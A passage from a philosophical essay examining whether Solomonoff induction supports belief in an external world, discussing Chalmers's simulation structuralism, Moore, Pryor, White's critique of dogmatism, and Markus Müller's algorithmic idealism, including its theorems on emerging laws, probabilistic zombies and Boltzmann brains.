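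Huemer answers that we can know some probabilities without evidence. He lists Beebe among the philosophers who doubt this. Such critics usually say that we learn probabilities from experience, for instance by tossing many coins and concluding that heads comes up half the time. Huemer replies that the tosses support this conclusion only if we already have some reason to think that they make it more probable. If that reason also comes from experience, we need another reason to trust it, and so on without end. He concludes that we must at some point rely on a judgement of probability that doesn't come from evidence.

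This is a good reply to someone who accepts ordinary reasoning about coins but rejects every prior judgement of probability. But it doesn't establish which judgements are correct, so we can't use it to choose the machine for measuring program length.

### When a simulated table is a table

Chalmers avoids most of this dispute by denying that a good simulation would deceive us. The usual sceptical argument has two premises: we can't know that no demon or computer produces our experiences, and if we can't know that, we can't know that we have hands. Chalmers rejects the second premise. In his view, people who have always lived in a detailed simulation have hands and sit at tables, though the hands and tables are ultimately computational. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* compares their situation to living in a universe with a level of computation beneath its physics.

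His later argument starts from what physical words mean. "Mass" means whatever property plays a certain role in the world, such as making things resist a push. Take the claim that there is an object with a mass of two kilograms three metres from me. Chalmers translates it into the claim that there are an object x and two quantities φ and ψ, such that φ plays the role of mass, ψ plays the role of distance, φ(x) = 2 and ψ(x, me) = 3. The translation doesn't mention what φ and ψ are made of. The argument then has two premises:

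- Every physical claim is equivalent to a structural claim of this kind.
- If such a claim is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in a complete simulation of that world.

Ordinary physical claims are therefore true in the simulation. The second premise covers only positive claims, because a simulation can contain extra things, such as a computer that somebody might switch off.

A structural theory needs some limits on which relations can play its roles. Around 1927, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap noticed that without such limits, every world with the right number of objects satisfies the theory. The six-entry dictionary that turned doubling fractions into a pendulum raised the same problem. Chalmers therefore requires the properties to be reasonably natural and to stand in the right causal relations.

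One objection is that a simulation of the Empire State Building doesn't weigh 331 million kilograms, since it might run on circuits that weigh a few grams. Chalmers answers that "mass" refers to whatever plays the role of mass in the speaker's own world. The simulated building therefore lacks mass in the sense we use the word outside the simulation, but has mass in the sense used by people who have always lived inside it. Vogel objects that real and simulated space differ in structure, for example because simulated space is less fundamental and its laws could be broken. Chalmers replies that physicists might discover the same about our own space or mass, and we would not conclude that nothing has mass. That reply seems right for tables and hands, though accepting it means giving up claims about what is fundamental.

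Structuralism removes the need to show that a simulation takes more bits than an ordinary world. If both contain tables, someone can believe in tables without knowing which world they are in. *Epistemic isomorphism in response to the argument from error* goes further and concludes that, if the two hypotheses have the same explanatory structure, the choice between them is epistemically irrelevant. That overstates the point, because people in a simulation would have good reason to care whether someone could switch it off.

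Chalmers still needs an argument from explanation in some cases. If experiences arise at random and just happen to form an orderly life, nothing has the structure of a table, and our ordinary beliefs are false. He rules this out because it leaves the order of experience unexplained. The comparison here is much easier than Russell's or Vogel's, since a random source has almost no chance of producing a long orderly record.

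Chalmers holds that any reasonable explanation of the order in our experience must contain the relevant structure. The short rule about powers of two is a small counterexample, because it reproduced one cell's record without computing any cells. If a similar rule could produce the experiences of a whole human life, they would have an explanation that is neither a simulation nor a coincidence, but there would be no tables, real or simulated. Structuralism can't exclude such a rule, so Chalmers would have to argue, as Russell did, that a world with tables is the better explanation.

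## Whether belief in an external world depends on its being the simplest explanation

Russell and Vogel try to show that real objects explain experience more simply than the alternatives do, and Huemer's argument requires at least that they explain it about as simply. But people believed in tables long before anyone made these comparisons. Someone can also be very sure that there is an external world and much less sure that it is the simplest explanation of their experience. If that is reasonable, belief in an external world has some support that doesn't come from simplicity.

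### Two arguments that the best program contains a world

One way to argue that the shortest program for our sense data computes a world starts from intuition:

1. Intuitively, the simplest explanation of our experience is that we are particular observers in an external world.
2. Solomonoff induction gives the most weight to the simplest explanation.
3. So the programs with the most weight compute a world and read off what an observer in it experiences.

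The argument works only if "simplest" means the same thing in both premises. If it means "has the shortest program", the first premise is a claim about the result of a search that nobody can complete, rather than an intuition, and it is also what the argument was supposed to prove. If it means "easiest for people to grasp", the second premise is doubtful, because the two kinds of simplicity often differ. The cellular automaton Rule 30 takes eight bits to state, yet its middle column looks random. "She's annoyed with him" is easy to grasp, but a program that recognises annoyance would be very long.

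Intuition also doesn't settle whether solipsism is simpler than an external world. A single mind sounds simpler than a planet with billions of people, but a planet governed by laws sounds simpler than a mind that happens to have perfectly coordinated experiences.

Another argument leaves intuitive simplicity out:

1. We are observers in an external world.
2. Solomonoff induction converges on the truth.
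3. So it converges on programs that compute a world and read off what an observer in it experiences.

This argument seems to beg the question. Anyone who wonders whether the method leads to belief in an external world is considering two possibilities, that there might be a world the method misses or that the method might be right and there might be no world. Each premise rules out one of these possibilities, so together they assume an answer to the question.

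This matters if the argument is meant to support realism, but not if a confident realist only uses it to guess which programs are shortest. Similarly, if I know that Paris is the capital of France and I trust my encyclopaedia, I can reasonably infer without opening it that it names Paris as the capital, but I can't then cite the unread entry as further evidence about Paris. The realist's guess about programs is still shaky, because the convergence theorems cover only predictions.

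### The two credences

Let E be the claim that there is an external world, and S the claim that the shortest program for our sense data computes one. Given a fixed machine and encoding, S is a mathematical claim, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would know whether it was true. People can't find out for certain, but they can still have a credence, or degree of belief, in it.

Suppose someone gives E a credence of 0.99 and S a credence of 0.8. The figure for E is in the spirit of Schwitzgebel, who calls one chapter of his book "1% Skepticism". The rules of probability require that

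P(E) = P(E | S) × 0.8 + P(E | not S) × 0.2.

The first term can't exceed 0.8, so the second must be at least 0.19, and P(E | not S) must be at least 0.19 ÷ 0.2 = 0.95. If this person learned that the shortest program contains no world, they would still be at least 95% sure that there is one. The table gives this minimum for other credences in S, with P(E) kept at 0.99.

| Credence in S | Lowest possible credence in E if S is false |
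|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0 |

Someone who let the shortest program alone decide whether there is an external world (E) would believe in one if it was the simplest explanation of their sense data (S) and disbelieve in it otherwise. If their credence in S was 0.8, their credence in E should also be 0.8. If their credence in E is 0.99, the rest of their confidence comes from something else. So only people who are almost as sure of S as they are of E can base their belief on the shortest program alone.

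The same figures limit how far this person can trust the method. They must give a probability of at least 0.19 to there being a world that the shortest program leaves out, so they can be at most 81% sure that if there is a world, the shortest program contains one. The argument from the method's convergence on the truth can't persuade them to raise their credence in S, because they already doubt the argument's second premise.

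A defender of the method might object that the shortest program doesn't have all the weight. If the shortest program contains no world but 38 physical programs are each one bit longer, each has half its weight and together they outweigh it 19 to 1, so E has a probability of 95% even though S is false. This could happen if the programs were nearly the same length, but if the physical programs were 100 bits longer, it would take about 2.4 × 10^31 of them to produce the same result. Someone who would keep their credence in E at 0.95 however much longer the physical programs were can't be relying on program length.

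### What else could support the belief

G. E. Moore offered a proof of the external world in 1939 that doesn't mention explanation. He held up one hand and said "Here is one hand", then held up the other and said "and here is another". Hands are external things, so external things exist. Moore thought this met the usual standards for a proof because the premises differed from the conclusion, the conclusion followed from them, and he knew them to be true, though he didn't claim that he could prove them.

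Few people who doubt the conclusion will accept the premises, because anyone who thinks they may be dreaming will also doubt that they see a hand. Moore has a better argument about which belief to give up when beliefs conflict. In *Four Forms of Scepticism*, he lists the assumptions that led Russell to deny that anyone knows for certain that they are holding a pencil, and says he is more certain that he does know this than he is of any of those assumptions. By the same reasoning, someone who discovered that S was false could be more certain that they have hands than of any theory connecting short programs with truth.

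A belief may have the support that an account describes even if the believer is surer of the belief than of the account. A child may be surer that 7 × 8 = 56 than of any axioms for arithmetic. Moore himself agreed with Russell that his knowledge of the pencil had to rest on an analogical or inductive argument. So someone with credences of 0.99 and 0.8 might still depend on simplicity of some kind, and only doubt that program length on a chosen machine measures it correctly.

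James Pryor goes further in separating belief in an external world from explanation in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (2000). He holds that when it looks to you as if there is a hand in front of you, that experience by itself gives you some justification for believing there is one. You don't first need a reason to think you aren't being deceived. You can lose this justification, for example if you learn that somebody has filled the room with holograms. But until something like that happens, you can believe in the hand without comparing it with other explanations.

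Roger White's *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006) shows that this fits badly with Bayesian reasoning. Let V be the hypothesis that there is no world and that something else produces exactly the experiences x that you are about to have. Since V predicts x with certainty, learning x changes its probability to

P(V | x) = P(V) ÷ P(x),

which can't be lower than P(V). If V starts at 0.5% and the experiences had a probability of one half, V rises to 1%. Seeing a hand therefore makes this kind of deception slightly more probable. A Bayesian who ends up confident that V is false must have been at least as confident before looking, so the confidence comes from the prior. Someone who follows Pryor can reject the Bayesian rules, but then they aren't using Solomonoff induction to decide what to believe. If they keep the rules, they need a prior that already counts against V.

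The remaining option is to doubt that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Because probabilities must add up to 1, programs must eventually become less probable as they get longer. But a prior could still make longer programs more probable up to a length of 10^20 bits. A verbatim list of eighty years of experience takes about 2.5 × 10^15 bits, so every program that matters to a human being could fall within that range. The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 therefore gives no reason by itself to think that the shorter of two programs that produce a person's experiences is more likely to be true.

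Without a preference for simplicity, we would have no reason to expect an observed pattern to continue rather than break in one of countless ways at the next observation. It makes more sense to distrust simplicity only when choosing between programs that always make the same predictions. If two programs predict different things, later observations can show whether favouring the shorter one was a good idea, and it often is. No observation can show this when their predictions never differ, so past successes give no comparable reason to use simplicity to decide which program describes what exists.

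Nobody concludes from the short formula for harbour tides that there is no ocean, but people have other evidence for the ocean, such as having been in it. If a short formula predicted everything a person would ever experience, there would be no other evidence, and belief in an external world would have to rest on something like Moore's certainty or on the prior. Distrust of simplicity explains why a realist might not give up E on learning that S is false, but not why they should have given E a probability of 0.99 to begin with.

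### Whether missing a real world would be a failure

A committed user of Solomonoff induction can object that this worry assumes an external world and then asks whether the method can be relied on to find it. The method starts from observations and may consider non-physical hypotheses along with physical ones. If there is a world, the reasoner will probably discover this fairly soon. If something simpler explains the observations better, the reasoner will not believe in a world, and on this view that result is acceptable even if the world exists.

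If computing an external world helps with prediction, a program that does so could plausibly overtake a cruder rule "fairly soon". Suppose the crude rule assigns 99% probability to one value for each bit of experience and is right 99% of the time. It loses about 0.081 bits per observation. Suppose also that the program that computes the world predicts every bit correctly but is 1,160,000 bits longer, with Hutter's 160,000 bits for physics and a million for the bridge rule. The crude rule's accumulated loss equals this extra length after about 14 million observations, or 14 seconds of vision at a million bits a second.

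If computing the world doesn't improve predictions, further observations won't favour a program that does so. In the example of the cells whose record followed the powers of two, the observer could have kept recording for ever without the program that computed the cells becoming more probable relative to the shorter rule. The method will therefore detect a real world only if that world leaves traces that no shorter rule can reproduce.

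Ending up without the belief in a case like that may not be a failure of reasoning. A jury that hears no good evidence against a guilty defendant should acquit, and the jurors haven't reasoned badly even though their verdict is wrong about what happened. The observer of the cells could give the same defence, provided that the Solomonoff prior is the right standard for reasoning about what exists. A realist who is surer of E than of S doubts exactly that, so the reply only describes how the disagreement looks to someone who already accepts the method.

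The reply is more convincing against people who would restrict the prior because they fear the method will give the wrong answer. Being surer of E than of S doesn't commit anyone to restricting the prior, since a person can include every program in it and still decline to treat the method's result as final.

Starting with the observations also changes which questions seem natural. In many puzzles about one's place in the world, the world is fixed and the question is which of its inhabitants one is. Someone using Solomonoff induction can instead start with fixed memories and feelings and ask what kind of world, if any, surrounds them. The question of why one isn't a quark is then less obviously a separate puzzle, because whether there are any quarks depends on whether a world containing them explains those memories and feelings well.

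### What to do if the two conflict

Suppose researchers find a program that prints everything a person has experienced so far without computing a world. It is 200 bits shorter than the shortest known physical program that does so, and the two make the same predictions about all future experience. A shorter physical program might exist, but based on these two alone, the odds against an external world are 2^200 (about 10^60) to 1. The person could change the prior, revise their belief in an external world, or use Solomonoff induction only for prediction.

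Changing the prior means giving physical programs more weight, or giving the others none. To reach 99% for the physical program, the person has to shift the odds by about 207 bits, 200 to cancel the difference in length and nearly 7 more to reach 99 to 1. The obvious worry is that this is cheating. Anyone can choose a machine on which the shortest program predicts that their desk is about to turn into an elephant, but that prediction soon fails. When two programs make the same predictions, shifting weight between them doesn't reduce accuracy, and no observation could show whether the shift was correct.

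We would be counting the evidence twice if we adopted a prior that favours physics because our universe looks as if it came from one. Suppose some observations favour one hypothesis by 10 to 1. If we build those odds into the prior and then update on the same observations, we get 100 to 1 from evidence that supports only 10 to 1.

A better defence is that a prior is meant to express what someone considers plausible before seeing any evidence, and a formula can express this badly. If the person would have rejected odds of 10^60 to 1 against an external world before they heard of the new program, changing the formula corrects a mistake. But they have then built their confidence in an external world into the prior, so they can't use the prior to justify that confidence.

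Changing the belief means accepting the odds and no longer believing in an external world. The person would then have to deny the existence of the researchers whose finding prompted the change. This is an objection to changing the belief, but not a decisive one, because the person could check the program by hand, and the calculation would be part of their experience whether or not anyone else existed.

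The choice of machine is a more serious problem. If two machines can each run the other's programs using a 100-bit interpreter, switching between them could erase the new program's advantage in length, so the two programs might be equally long on another reasonable machine. Before giving up belief in an external world, the person would need a reason to prefer the first machine, and more confidence in that reason than in having hands. An advantage of a billion bits would survive any reasonable change of machine, but it would persuade only someone who already thought that shorter programs are more likely to be true even when they make the same predictions as longer ones.

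Using the method only for prediction avoids the conflict, because both programs give the same forecasts. *Algorithmic idealism* defends a principled version of this approach, arguing that the foundations of physics should start from what an agent should expect to observe next rather than from what is true of the world, and that quantum theory, as physicists use it, already answers the question of what to expect. This response requires nothing of Solomonoff induction beyond what its theorems establish. But it neither supports nor undermines E, so a realist who adopts it still needs Moore's certainty, Pryor's account of perception or some other support.

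It also has a practical drawback. Suppose the person is writing a will so that their daughter can afford a house after they die. Both programs predict the same meeting with the solicitor, gratitude from the daughter and sense of relief, and the data stop when the person dies. Those predictions are enough if the person wants only the relief, but if they want their daughter to have the house, they need to know whether she exists when they no longer observe anything, and the two programs differ on that.

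## Predicting experience without assuming a world

Someone who uses Solomonoff induction only for prediction can stay neutral about the external world. A bolder view is that experience is basic and the world is a consequence of it. On this view, the prior gives weight directly to experiences, and worlds appear only inside the programs that produce those experiences.

Finney's 2005 proposal, known as UDASSA, combines the universal distribution with the "absolute self-selection assumption", that one should reason as if one's present observer-moment were a random draw from all possible ones. The weight of an observer-moment is the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict, one compares the weights of the observer-moments that contain one's present memories. If those in which the sun rises tomorrow have a total weight of 2^(−300), and those in which it doesn't have 2^(−320), the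 odds on a sunrise are about a million to one. When several worlds contain the same observer-moment, their programs all add to its weight, so one needn't first decide which world one is in.

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, has also proposed putting the prior on subjective states instead of worlds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains that this adds a metaphysics for which its defenders give little argument. His complaint seems fair, because a prior over worlds can express an opinion about which world is real, whereas a prior over subjective states makes sense only if some experiences really are more likely to occur than others. The shortness of a program doesn't establish that they are.

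### Müller's postulates

The physicist Markus Müller has turned the idea into a mathematical theory. His paper *Law without law* (2017, published in *Quantum* in 2020) starts from the question "What will I see next?" When a photon meets a half-silvered mirror, physics gives a 50% chance of seeing it pass through. But suppose a company will scan a dying patient's brain and simulate it after her death, and she asks whether she will wake up in the simulation. A complete description of her body and the computer doesn't seem to answer her question. The simulated person will say that she woke up, whether or not the patient did. Müller wants one theory that covers both cases.

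His basic notion is the observer state, which contains everything an observer currently perceives or remembers, consciously or not. He represents it as a finite string of bits. Every finite string counts as an observer state, although hardly any of them correspond to a human or an animal. The theory then has three postulates:

1. To have a first-person perspective is to be in some observer state at any given moment.
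2. An observer in state x moves next to x0 or x1, and an algorithmic prior P fixes the chance of each. Anyone may choose P freely from a certain set, but must then keep to it.
3. The theory predicts only what holds for every choice of P.

An algorithmic prior is a rescaled version of the Solomonoff prior M. M's probabilities for a 0 and a 1 can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Müller therefore divides by their sum:

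P(a | x) = M(xa) ÷ (M(x0) + M(x1)).

If M gives 0.6 to a 0 and 0.3 to a 1, P gives them 2/3 and 1/3.

These numbers are objective chances, not degrees of belief. An insect that crawls over the edge of a table is likely to experience falling, even if it has no beliefs. The programs behind P serve only to define it, and Müller denies that any machine runs them. The individual bits also have no meaning by themselves. The set of algorithmic priors stays the same if every 0 and 1 is swapped, or under any other computable recoding that preserves the length of each string and the way longer strings extend shorter ones.

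Müller's 2018 draft of *Law without law* presents his theory as Solomonoff induction in reverse. Solomonoff showed that if a computable world produces the data, M will come to predict them. Müller argues that if M determines the probabilities of the data, the data will come to look as if a simple computable world had produced them.

### What he proves about laws

Müller's first theorem concerns regularities that a program can check. One example, for strings of ten bits or more, is containing at least 90% ones. A string with this property can always keep it, because adding another 1 never lowers the proportion. Suppose an observer's state has had a property of this kind at each of the first n steps, and let pₙ be the chance that it loses the property at the next step. Müller proves that the sum p₀ + p₁ + p₂ + … is finite, so pₙ approaches zero. The sum is at most the length of the shortest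 program that checks the property, plus a constant, so simple regularities tend to settle sooner than complicated ones.

For most values of n, an observer who has seen n ones and nothing else has roughly a 1/n chance, or a little less, of seeing a 0 next. The chance is higher when n has a short description. After exactly 10^100 ones, for example, a 0 is more likely because the program "print 10^100 ones, then a zero" is short. There are infinitely many such exceptional numbers, so the formal convergence is extremely slow, though a typical observer would hardly notice them.

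The second theorem covers laws that give only probabilities, as quantum mechanics does. Let μ be any computable law that assigns probabilities to successive bits, and let K(μ) be the length of its shortest program. Then

P{ P(b | x₁…xₙ) − μ(b | x₁…xₙ) → 0 for both values of b } ≥ 2^(−K(μ)).

With probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the observer's real chances will approach those of μ. The proof uses Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which applies to a set of infinite strings that has probability 1 under μ. Since M dominates μ, and P is never smaller than M, the same set has probability at least 2^(−K(μ)) under P.

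Müller says that observers will see simple laws "with high probability", but this theorem doesn't prove it. For a law with a 10-bit program, it guarantees a chance of at least 1/1,024. For Hutter's 160,000 bits of physics, the guaranteed minimum is 2^(−160,000). The bounds favour simple laws over complicated ones, but they leave open the possibility that an observer's chances never settle on any computable law. Müller says he doesn't know whether they settle with total probability 1, and he assumes from then on that they do.

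Müller defends the assumption by suggesting that observers might forget. An observer who lost most of her memory would begin again and have another chance to settle on a law. If each attempt had an independent 1/1,024 chance of success, about 710 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success, and enough attempts would make it almost certain. But the postulates don't allow forgetting, because each state contains all the earlier ones. The current FAQ accompanying *Algorithmic idealism* calls this the "erasure problem". He is still looking for a version of the theory that allows information to be lost and keeps the theorems.

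### Whether a law amounts to a world

Suppose that a simple law μ comes to govern the states of an observer called Alice. Müller defines a "computational ontological model" of μ as a process that changes step by step, together with a rule that determines Alice's state from the state of the process. This rule serves as both a locator and a bridge rule. The process must be computable, each step may depend only on the previous one, and the observations must have the probabilities that μ gives them.

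At least one simple model always exists, because a universal machine can run the shortest program for μ and use random bits to determine the outcomes of chance events. Alice can then explain what she sees in terms of what happens in the machine's working memory, much as an astronomer explains a spot in a telescope as a moon of Jupiter. This is what Müller means by the emergence of an external world. He doesn't expect Alice to discover a Turing machine's tape around her, since many processes are models of the same μ. She would choose a natural or useful one, though he concedes that "natural" may be hard to define.

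Müller also expects such a world to have a simple beginning. Computations typically start in a simple state and grow more complicated, so if Alice traces her world back far enough, she should arrive at something like the Big Bang. Cosmologists often ask why our universe began in such an orderly state, and Müller thinks his theory removes the need for a special mechanism to explain it. He supports this view with the behaviour of typical computations and known links between program length and entropy (a measure of disorder), but it isn't one of his theorems.

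The definition of a model is too weak to guarantee an external world. A process meets every condition if its state is just the string of bits Alice has received so far, μ gives the chance of the next bit, and the reading rule copies the string. Such a process contains nothing except Alice's own record. Müller's result therefore guarantees a program behind the observations, but not one that computes anything unobserved. Like everyone else, he needs the work-tape assumption to get a world in the ordinary sense.

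Müller can reply that he never meant to prove more. According to his FAQ, the external world is real but not fundamental, and the theory isn't straightforwardly a form of idealism, since it isn't directly about consciousness. It also differs from an idealism that relabels the physicist's particles as ideas, because it has its own rule for what happens next. A brick would still hurt Alice if she ran into it, but the pain is a future observation, which μ predicts whether or not the best model of μ contains a brick.

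### When two observers share a world

If each observer has a private law, nothing guarantees that they will share a world. Suppose Alice meets another guinea pig, Bob. The laws of her world give some chance that Bob's brain will next register a sunrise. Under the postulates, P also gives a chance that Bob himself will next see a sunrise, and this chance depends only on Bob's own state. The two chances could differ.

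Müller proves that they converge under certain conditions:

- A computable law governs Alice's states in the long run.
- A computable rule picks out Bob's state in her world.
- Bob's state keeps growing for ever and never loses a bit.

Under these conditions, the difference between the two chances shrinks to zero with probability 1 under the laws of Alice's world. This again follows from Solomonoff's convergence theorem, because Bob's chances in Alice's world are computable, so P approaches them as his string gets longer.

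The result is weaker than it sounds because the rule can pick out any growing record, such as a rain gauge's log. The postulates already count every string as an observer state, so the theorem provides no evidence that guinea pigs have experiences and rain gauges don't. It shows only that if a perspective corresponds to Bob's brain, that perspective's chances eventually match those Alice would calculate.

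Before they match, Bob is what Müller calls a "probabilistic zombie", after the philosophers' zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no experience. Bob does have a perspective, but what Alice sees happen to him is a poor guide to what he is likely to experience. She might see him watch the sunrise while, from his own point of view, he almost certainly saw something else. Müller admits that we lack the intuitions and the words to describe this without mathematics.

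Suppose Alice's world of cells follows Rule 30 and Bob records one cell, so an 88-bit program computes everything he will see. For simplicity, let P mix only two hypotheses, this program with a starting weight of 2^(−88) and a fair coin with the rest. After n bits, the ratio of the program's weight to the coin's is about 2^(−88) to 2^(−n).

| Bits in Bob's record | Chance of the Rule 30 bit next, in Alice's world | The same chance from Bob's perspective |
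|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50% |
| 88 | 100% | 75% |
| 92 | 100% | 97% |
| 98 | 100% | 99.95% |

Bob is a zombie until his record is about as long as the program for his world. At that length, the program also becomes shorter than a verbatim list of the record's contents. Müller proposes more generally that Bob is a zombie for Alice if describing his state takes far fewer bits than describing the laws of her world and his place in it. Müller calls this a reasonable conjecture and gives reasons for it, but no proof.

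For humans, the stage would last only about two minutes if we use Hutter's figure for physics and allow a million bits for the bridge rule. This holds even if a crude method could compress visual data to a hundredth of its length.

The condition that Bob's state grows forever causes more trouble. Müller imagines a meteorite that has a 99% chance of killing Bob in Alice's world. The postulates always give Bob a next state, so from his own perspective he can't die, but we can't tell from them what he would experience instead. Müller suspects that Bob survives with all his memories only because the theory leaves out forgetting. If so, the present theory is wrong about the kind of exotic case it was meant to handle.

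### Boltzmann brains

Some cosmological models describe a universe so large that random motions of matter occasionally assemble a working brain with false memories of life on a planet. Cosmologists call these observers Boltzmann brains, and most of them would soon see something chaotic or fall apart. Suppose a universe contains one ordinary person, Bob, and 10^90 Boltzmann brains in exactly his observer state, x. If he is equally likely to be any of these observers, he should expect his experience to become chaotic at any moment.

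According to the abstract of *Algorithmic idealism*, you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are. Müller thinks it is meaningless to ask which brain in state x is Bob, because Bob is the state itself, but one can still ask what follows x. There are two ways a program could predict chaos by tracking a Boltzmann brain. It could search the universe in some simple, haphazard order and print whatever brain states it finds, but this short program would almost never have printed x. Or it could search specifically for x, but then it must contain a full description of x, which makes it very long. A program that tracks Bob on his planet avoids both problems, so it gets most of the weight and ordinary experience continues.

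A believer in physical worlds can reach a similar conclusion by weighing locators. On Hutter's figures, coordinates for a brain-sized region and one second of history take about 340 bits, so Bob has a weight of 2^(−340) within the program for his universe. Since 10^90 is about 2^299, the Boltzmann brains together outweigh him unless their addresses are at least 299 bits longer than his. Suppose a random region has a chance of 2^(−1,000) of matching his memories, which is surely far too generous. A universe with 10^90 matches then needs about 2^1,299 regions, and each address takes about 1,299 bits. Together the matches have a weight of

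2^299 × 2^(−1,299) = 2^(−1,000),

which is 2^660 times smaller than Bob's. Enlarging the universe a thousandfold doesn't help them. There would be a thousand times as many, but each address would be ten bits longer.

Both arguments depend on Bob having a short address. If nothing distinguished his region from the other 2^1,299, his address would also take 1,299 bits, and the Boltzmann brains would outweigh him by 10^90 to 1, as simple counting suggests. Müller assumes that the rule for finding Bob is not too complex. That is plausible if ordinary observers live near the beginning of the universe's history and most Boltzmann brains form much later, since an early date takes fewer bits to write. But it is a further assumption about the universe, so the claim "however many there are" doesn't follow from the postulates alone.

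The two approaches may also have different consequences for cosmology. Some cosmologists reject models with too many Boltzmann brains because we don't seem to be such brains. Müller thinks this reasoning fails, because the number of copies has no effect on what anyone will see. Someone who gives weight to physical worlds can still consider a model less credible if it makes our orderly observations improbable. *Algorithmic idealism* credits the physicist Sean Carroll with another objection, which needs no prior over locations. A theory that gives you reason to think you are a Boltzmann brain undermines itself, because your memories of the evidence for it would then be false.

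### Where the order comes from

Like Müller's postulates, the rule that the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 does not mention a world. This rule is easier to state than his postulates and doesn't depend on a choice of machine. If it were true, an observer who had seen a million ones would still have an even chance of seeing a zero next, and no regularity could be expected to continue. The order in Müller's theory therefore comes from his choice of prior. *Algorithmic idealism* makes this explicit in its second postulate, which bases the chances on a universal method of induction.

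He gives two reasons for the choice. One compares observer states to balls in an urn. In mathematics, we draw a string by describing it, and strings with short descriptions are easier to draw. This explains how to define the prior, but not why states that are easy to describe should be more likely to occur. His better reason is that Solomonoff induction would make successful predictions wherever we can check them against physics, so it is natural to extend it to cases that physics doesn't cover. A realist can reply that induction succeeds in ordinary cases because there is a law-governed world, so its success there is no reason to expect it to determine anyone's chances if there is no such world.

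Müller's theory is economical because it replaces a separate assumption for each law with a single assumption about induction. But a realist who applies the Solomonoff prior to physical worlds also expects simple laws, so the orderliness of experience is not evidence for Müller's theory over this form of realism.

Dependence on the choice of machine is harder to dismiss here than it is for a reasoner who only wants to predict. For any particular record and almost any probability, some machine assigns that probability to the next bit. Müller accepts this and compares it with an earlier change in physics. Newton's mechanics fixes what will happen, quantum theory fixes only the probabilities, and his own theory fixes only a set of probability distributions that agree in the long run. The comparison shows that such a theory is coherent, but it doesn't determine how many sunrises make another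 one probable, or how long Bob remains a zombie. The patient who asks about her simulation wants a probability for her next experience, and different machines can assign different ones.

### What could refute it

No finite set of observations can contradict the postulates, because every algorithmic prior gives every finite string a nonzero probability. Müller instead judges the theory by the general kind of world it predicts. He says in his FAQ that quantum experiments would count against the theory if it turned out to imply that observers typically find a completely classical world.

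His attempt to derive quantum behaviour from the theory involves a Bell experiment. Alice's device and a distant one each have settings 0 and 1, and each gives a result of +1 or −1. E₀₁ is the average product of the results when Alice's device is set to 0 and the distant one to 1, and the other averages are defined the same way. If the devices follow shared instructions and can't signal to each other, E₀₀ + E₀₁ + E₁₀ − E₁₁ can't exceed 2. Quantum theory allows up to 2√2 (about 2.83).

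Müller imagines four equally likely sets of instructions, each with a blank for one of Alice's two settings. Whenever she meets a blank, she returns to her state before the run and remembers nothing of the run. Her future depends only on her present state, so she cannot detect this return even with a clock. In the runs she remembers, the results always differ when both settings are 1 and always agree otherwise. The sum is then 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4.

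This exceeds the quantum limit as well as the classical one, so it doesn't explain why the maximum in nature is 2.83. It also requires observers who forget, and the theory has not yet been extended to allow them. Müller describes the result as preliminary.

Müller finds further support in a thought experiment by Bong and colleagues with four observers, two of whom can't report their results without disturbing the experiment. If quantum predictions hold there, no single probability distribution covers what all four see, unless one gives up either a principle of locality or the assumption that settings are chosen freely. Müller takes this as a sign that observers needn't share a single world of facts. But others can give up one of those assumptions instead, and even someone who accepts his reading has no particular reason to adopt algorithmic probability.

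Nobody else can check the theory's most distinctive predictions. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (Sienicki, 2024) presents the theory sympathetically but lists empirical testability and the role of agreement between observers among its limitations. Müller replies in his FAQ that success with public predictions would be evidence for the private ones. This argument would be strong if the public predictions were unusual, but a rival theory that also predicts simple laws gets the same support from them, even if it disagrees about what the patient will experience.

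The difference could matter in practice. Müller argues that a closed simulation, one that takes no information from outside, only displays a computation that exists mathematically anyway. On this view, running a closed simulation in which a guinea pig suffers would be ethically unproblematic, because her chances of suffering are the same whether or not anyone runs it. If people interact with the simulation, however, their choices do affect her. Anyone who ran the closed simulation because of this argument would be relying on the part of the theory that has no independent evidence.

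## Restricting the prior to physical hypotheses, and what it costs

Müller starts from experience and derives as much of a world as he can. A realist can instead build a world into the prior, for instance by giving every non-physical hypothesis a weight of zero. The realist is then certain that there is an external world, because the prior contains no alternative. But the realist still has to predict experience with the remaining hypotheses, and some of those are as unwelcome as solipsism.

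### Three ways to favour physics

A restricted prior keeps only the physical programs and rescales their weights to add up to 1. A milder prior keeps every program but gives extra weight to the physical ones, so that they start with, say, 99% of the total. The realist can also keep the weighting formula and choose a universal machine on which the physical programs are short.

Such a machine is easy to design. If the first bit of its program is 0, it runs a built-in copy of the laws of physics and reads the rest of the program as a locator and a bridge rule. If the first bit is 1, it runs the rest as an ordinary program. Every old program still works but becomes one bit longer, while a program for physics no longer has to include Hutter's 160,000 bits of laws. However, the machine favours only the laws built into it, so programs for other physical worlds get no shorter.

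The obvious objection is that the same trick works for any prediction, including that the desk will turn into an elephant. It only requires a machine with a one-bit program that prints all of someone's observations so far, followed by the elephant. Because that program fits every past observation, a lifetime of experience is no evidence against it.

The realist can reply that the physics machine is less contrived than the elephant machine. An ordinary machine could imitate the physics machine with an interpreter that stores the laws of physics, but to imitate the elephant machine it would need an interpreter that stores a whole life. This difference is real, but it is measured from the ordinary machine, and the realist needs a reason to treat that machine as the standard. Openly giving physics extra weight is just as arbitrary, but it at least makes clear how much the realist has assumed.

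### The cost of leaving everything in

Let w be the share of the prior's weight that physical programs have before any data arrive. Write M_phys for the mixture of physical programs alone and M_other for the mixture of the rest. Then

M(x) = w·M_phys(x) + (1 − w)·M_other(x).

The last term is never negative, so M(x) is at least w·M_phys(x). Taking −log₂ of both sides, as in the dominance bound, gives

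−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ M_phys(x) + log₂(1/w).

A reasoner who keeps every program therefore loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than one who uses the restricted prior, whatever the data and however long they continue. If w is 2^(−20), about one in a million, the extra loss is at most 20 bits. Three confident mistakes, each giving a probability of 1% to the bit that arrives, produce about the same loss.

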